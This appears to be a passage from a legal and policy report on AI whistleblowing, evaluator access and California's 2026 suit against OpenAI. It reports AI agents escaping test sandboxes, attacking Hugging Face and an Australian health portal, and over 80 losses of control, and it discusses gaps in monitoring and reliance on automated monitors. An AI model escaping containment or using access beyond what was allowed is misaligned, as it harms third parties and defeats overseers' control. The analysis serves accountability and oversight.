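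Even private interviews can expose an employee as the source of a disclosure. METR spoke in depth with nine researchers at OpenAI, and if its report had included an embarrassing fact known to only two of them, the company could easily have guessed the source. Interviewing more people than necessary and asking everyone the same questions would help. In its later review of Anthropic, METR combined employee interviews with internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Access to such data gives an evaluator a better chance of confirming an employee's account from documents, so that it does not have to quote her.

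Written rules on sharing information would be the easiest reform, and should appeal to employers too. A company that has told its staff which subjects and apps are off limits can enforce those limits without appearing to have invented them afterwards. Regulators have not supplied such rules. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the term.

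Model architecture is the hardest subject for any such rule. OpenAI suspected a leak about it, and Anthropic excludes it from what staff may freely tell METR. It is among the most valuable things a competitor could learn, but it can also determine whether people can still read a model's reasoning. A workable compromise might let an employee tell an evaluator that a new design reduces the company's ability to monitor a model, without explaining how the design works. The evaluator could then ask for the details through the approval process Anthropic describes.

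Evaluators' own staff need a different kind of protection. METR can survive without developers' money, but it needs access to their models. It announced in August that donors had committed around $71 million in six months, while the free credits it used at OpenAI were worth about $400,000. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A law could forbid a developer from ending an evaluation because a tester had reported deception to the authorities, as the EU's Whistleblower Directive may already do in Europe. It would be much harder to stop the developer from choosing a different evaluator for its next model.

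This dependence also makes an evaluator less useful as a channel for reports. An employee who tells METR that her company lied to it is asking METR to confront an organisation whose cooperation it needs, and METR has acknowledged that such considerations affected its judgement calls. If the evaluator does nothing, she has taken a risk for no benefit. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting her if she takes the same information to a regulator, and by ensuring that confidentiality agreements cannot stop the evaluator from doing so itself. California's legislature included a clause of the second kind in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, then removed it.

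## California's deception suit against OpenAI and what employees could have reported

METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only on terms that OpenAI accepted, whereas a state attorney general can demand records and sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The state's allegations resemble the warning about monitoring that two employees reportedly gave OpenAI's executives months before the break-in.

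### What the state alleges

The defendants in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but does not claim to have witnessed the events. It disputes three kinds of public assurance:

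- OpenAI said that it tested models in sandboxes, closed-off environments strong enough to stop them from doing damage outside. In July, agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.
- OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly and ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.
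- OpenAI said that it applied appropriate safeguards throughout development. The state alleges that it deliberately left safeguards out of experimental models, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its precautions were too weak.

The oversight claim looks easiest to test, because monitoring either ran during a given experiment or did not. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for.

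The point about missing safeguards is weaker evidence of deception, because testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do without them, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. But switching them off makes the sandbox more important. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states complained that the company had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

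OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which may overstate how similar the other incidents were to it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe.

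Proving that OpenAI deceived anyone would require knowing when its staff learned of the escapes, not just how many there were. The company's promise of secure sandboxes would look dishonest if staff had recorded dozens of escapes while the company was making it, but careless if they found most of them by searching old logs after July.

### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, after opening a formal investigation. The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

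OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can choose what to explain in a briefing and still not produce subpoenaed records that investigators could check for themselves. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the company published a policy on 16 September promising to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". That promise would be hard to defend if OpenAI was withholding incident records from the state weeks later.

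OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He listed what the company had done since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI does not care about safety, but it doesn't address whether the company's earlier assurances were false.

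The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the suit. Bonta announced no further step in the 22 November newsletter quoted in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might never see that account if the parties settle first.

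Employees could supply some of the missing evidence sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has invited "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an OpenAI employee who responds if she reasonably believes that her information discloses a violation. The section does not cover contractors, and the invitation gives them no extra protection.

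According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Section 1102.5 forbids policies that prevent reports of lawbreaking, but the state has not made this accusation a separate claim. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists only claims about unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Why the state used older laws

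California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in a criminal trial. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive a reasonable member of its audience, but not that the company knew the statement was false or that anyone relied on it and lost money.

Whether OpenAI's executives "ignored or missed" signs of escape therefore matters less than it would under most fraud laws. A claim of constant oversight could be deceptive whether they knew that their oversight was failing or missed the signs and spoke sincerely. A judge setting the penalty would still consider whether the company acted wilfully.

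OpenAI may argue that its blog posts about safety were contributions to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after the activist Marc Kasky accused it of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech when it directs them at potential customers. Nike had made some of its statements in press releases and letters to universities. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

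*Kasky* is most useful to the state when a company's claims are specific. A developer that sells access to its models and tells the public that it monitors every test is making a factual statement about its operations. If it says only that it "takes safety seriously", a court would probably treat that as puffery.

The public nuisance claim protects people who never read OpenAI's statements. Hugging Face was a victim of the agents whether or not anyone there believed OpenAI's assurances. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference, such as an obstruction to the free use of property, that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with an internet-connected computer. Vinyas contrasts this with other states' suits against OpenAI, which mostly concern harm to ChatGPT users.

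Courts have applied public nuisance law beyond its traditional targets before. In 2017 a Californian appeals court upheld a judgment against three paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The Hugging Face attack ended within days, unlike the hazard from paint that stayed on the walls, so the state will have to show that OpenAI's testing still creates a danger. The company will dispute this by pointing to its new safeguards.

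The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions of the Civil Code but not SB 53, and Vinyas lists no claim under that Act. The state could plausibly have brought one, since OpenAI's safety framework called for monitoring.

| | Unfair Competition Law | SB 53's ban on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the statement | Any business practice | Catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with a safety framework |
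| What makes it illegal | It is likely to deceive its audience | It is materially false or misleading |
| Does honest belief excuse it? | No | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies | Court orders and repayment | None in the ban's penalty provisions |

Bonta has not publicly explained the choice, but the older law has advantages. Under it, the state doesn't have to connect a stolen password or a hacked website to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state can also challenge assurances made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

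The smaller penalty, at most $2,500 per violation, can also add up to more than SB 53's, depending on how a court counts violations. It would take 400 violations to equal SB 53's maximum for one. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising, at $1,250 each. An appeals court reduced the total from about $344 million to $302 million in 2022.

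The older law also helps employees. Section 1102.5 protects reports of a violation of any state statute, including the Unfair Competition Law. Suppose a company tells customers that it monitors every test, and an engineer there knows that monitoring was off during some of them. She can report the claim as an unfair business practice without knowing whether whoever wrote it was sincere. That avoids the hardest question about SB 53, whether an employee must have reason to doubt the developer's good faith. The older law helps her less if the company made the claim only in a private message to an evaluator, since the claim could not have deceived the public.

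### The late notice to Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding health statistics. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Failing to tell a victim about a breach is different from lying about it, and the law treats it more leniently. Californian courts generally regard an omission as deceptive only if it contradicts something the company has said or conceals a fact that the company had a duty to disclose. The legal position in the Australian case could therefore have changed several times between June and September:

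- Until OpenAI's staff discovered the breach, they had nothing to conceal. The breach would still be evidence against any claim of constant oversight that the company made in that period.
- Once they knew, saying nothing to Australia was an omission. It was unlawful only if some law or earlier promise required the company to speak.
- If the company then described its safety record publicly and left the breach out, it may have told a half-truth. On 21 July OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". That could have misled readers if the people behind the announcement already knew about the Australian breach, although the word could also refer to the unusual skill of the attack.
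- From 16 September, OpenAI's own policy promised openness about such incidents. Further silence about one it knew of would have contradicted that promise.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. Unauthorised access to data does not usually meet the Act's definition of a critical safety incident if the access injures nobody, and the Act does not require developers to notify foreign governments.

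An employee who knew in August that Australia had still not been told of the breach would therefore have had a difficult choice about what to report and to whom. Hacking is a crime, but the main federal statute requires intentional access, and it is unsettled whether a company intends what an agent does against its wishes. She would have been safer reporting a specific public assurance that the breach contradicted. Telling the Australian authorities directly would have been riskier, because Section 1102.5 protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" without making clear whether a foreign one counts.

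### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

A developer that wants to list its shares must describe its risks to investors in a registration statement called an S-1. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had also filed confidentially for an offering that would value it at about $965 billion. By 10 November Anthropic had filed an amended S-1. Companies normally amend an S-1 while waiting for the SEC to declare it effective, so the offering was still pending then.

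In that November filing, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. In its public risk report in August, it had said that the pace of progress had not yet doubled. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, since the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, but the statement to investors carries much more legal risk.

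Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its effective registration statement contains a false statement or omits a material fact that the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court contrasted this section with the part of Rule 10b-5 that does not cover pure omissions. Leaving a fact out of an S-1 registration statement can therefore be unlawful even if leaving it out of a system card is lawful. For example, eWeek notes that companies must disclose government investigations as large as the one 42 states had opened into OpenAI.

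Vague warnings do not solve the problem. Facebook once told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused it. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning, and the Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the issue. A developer that warned agents "may" escape during testing, after dozens already had, would face the same argument.

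The Sarbanes-Oxley Act starts to protect employees later than they might expect. As the ruling on pending registration statements suggests, its whistleblower protection normally begins only when the S-1 takes effect. An engineer who thinks that a draft understates a danger has these options:

| Stage of the offering | Telling a manager | Telling the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 filed but not yet effective | Section 1102.5 in California, but probably not Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 |
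| S-1 effective | Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 | Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 |

At either stage, the federal laws protect her only if she reasonably believes that investors have been or are being misled, or that the company has broken another securities rule. A report such as "We told investors that we monitor every test, and we don't" would probably qualify, especially since the California suit. A gap in monitoring can now lead to penalties and costly court-ordered changes, so a reasonable investor would have more reason to care about it.

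### Three invented reports

Suppose that an engineer at a large, listed developer in San Francisco discovers one of the following:

- A manager sent an external evaluator a weaker model and called it the company's strongest. The real one can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The evaluator's finding is still private.
- The company's system card omits a test in which a new model gave expert help with a biological weapon. The card describes the other tests as reassuring.
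- The company tells customers and the public that it constantly monitors its agents during tests. For weeks, it ran some tests with no monitoring at all.

Her records give her a reasonable belief in each case, but she is not a "covered employee" under SB 53 because she does not work on safety. The EU column is about a colleague in Paris with the same evidence, because the European rules apply through national employment law.

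Protection also depends on which official receives the report. In the table, "official" means California's attorney general in the first two legal columns, the European Commission's AI Office in the EU column, and the SEC in the securities law column. If the engineer told only California's attorney general, section 1102.5 could protect her, but Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank would not.

| Report and recipient | California | S. 1792 (not enacted) | EU | Securities law |
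|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model: official | Probably protected | Unsettled | Probably protected | Only if the finding reached investors |
| Weaker model: evaluator | Probably not | No | Only if it runs the company's reporting channel | No |
| Weaker model: journalist | Probably not | No | Under conditions | No |
| Missing result: official | Protected | Probably protected | Unsettled | Unsettled |
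| Missing result: evaluator | Probably not | No | Only if it runs the company's reporting channel, and otherwise unsettled | No |
| Missing result: journalist | Probably not | No | Unsettled | No |
| False monitoring claim: official | Protected | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| False monitoring claim: evaluator | Probably not | No | Only if it runs the company's reporting channel | No |
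| False monitoring claim: journalist | Probably not | No | Under conditions | No |

The case of the weaker model is the hardest to fit into American law, because the lie was told to a private organisation. The California answer assumes that SB 53's ban covers statements to evaluators, which no court has yet confirmed. Under S. 1792, the federal bill, the answer depends on whether the hidden capability counts as a specific danger.

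She would be safer giving the evidence to the attorney general and asking the office to contact the evaluator than warning the evaluator herself, although the company might release the model in the meantime.

California has the clearest rules for the missing result, because the engineer can report it as a breach of SB 53's publication requirements. Those requirements call for only a summary, but the company would struggle to justify leaving out the most alarming test.

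Her colleague in Paris is in a less certain position. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their evaluations for the authorities, and this documentation is separate from the public system card. If the company gave the AI Office the full result, leaving it out of the card might not breach the Act. If it left the result out of both, or did nothing to reduce the danger, he would have a strong case. The securities question is also open, because it depends on whether the result would have mattered to investors, for instance by delaying the launch.

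Reporting the false monitoring claim has the broadest protection, because several laws forbid misleading customers or investors. The engineer still has to show what "constantly monitors" means. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If an automated monitor had covered every run and people saw only its alerts, the company could defend its claim. The claim would be much harder to defend against the engineer's records of tests with no monitoring at all.

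No American law in the table clearly protects her if she goes to a journalist. Boeing fired two auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, after they told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's controls over its financial reporting. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media, even though a news story may prompt the government to act.

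California law probably would not protect the engineer for talking to the journalist, but she would have two arguments. First, state courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy, though it is unsettled whether that covers telling a journalist or an evaluator about AI risks. Second, Section 1102.5 also protects an employee whose employer believes that she "may disclose" a violation to the government. If the company fired the engineer because it expected her to go to the attorney general next, she could have a claim even though her conversation with the journalist was unprotected. She would need evidence of that motive, such as an email about keeping her away from investigators.
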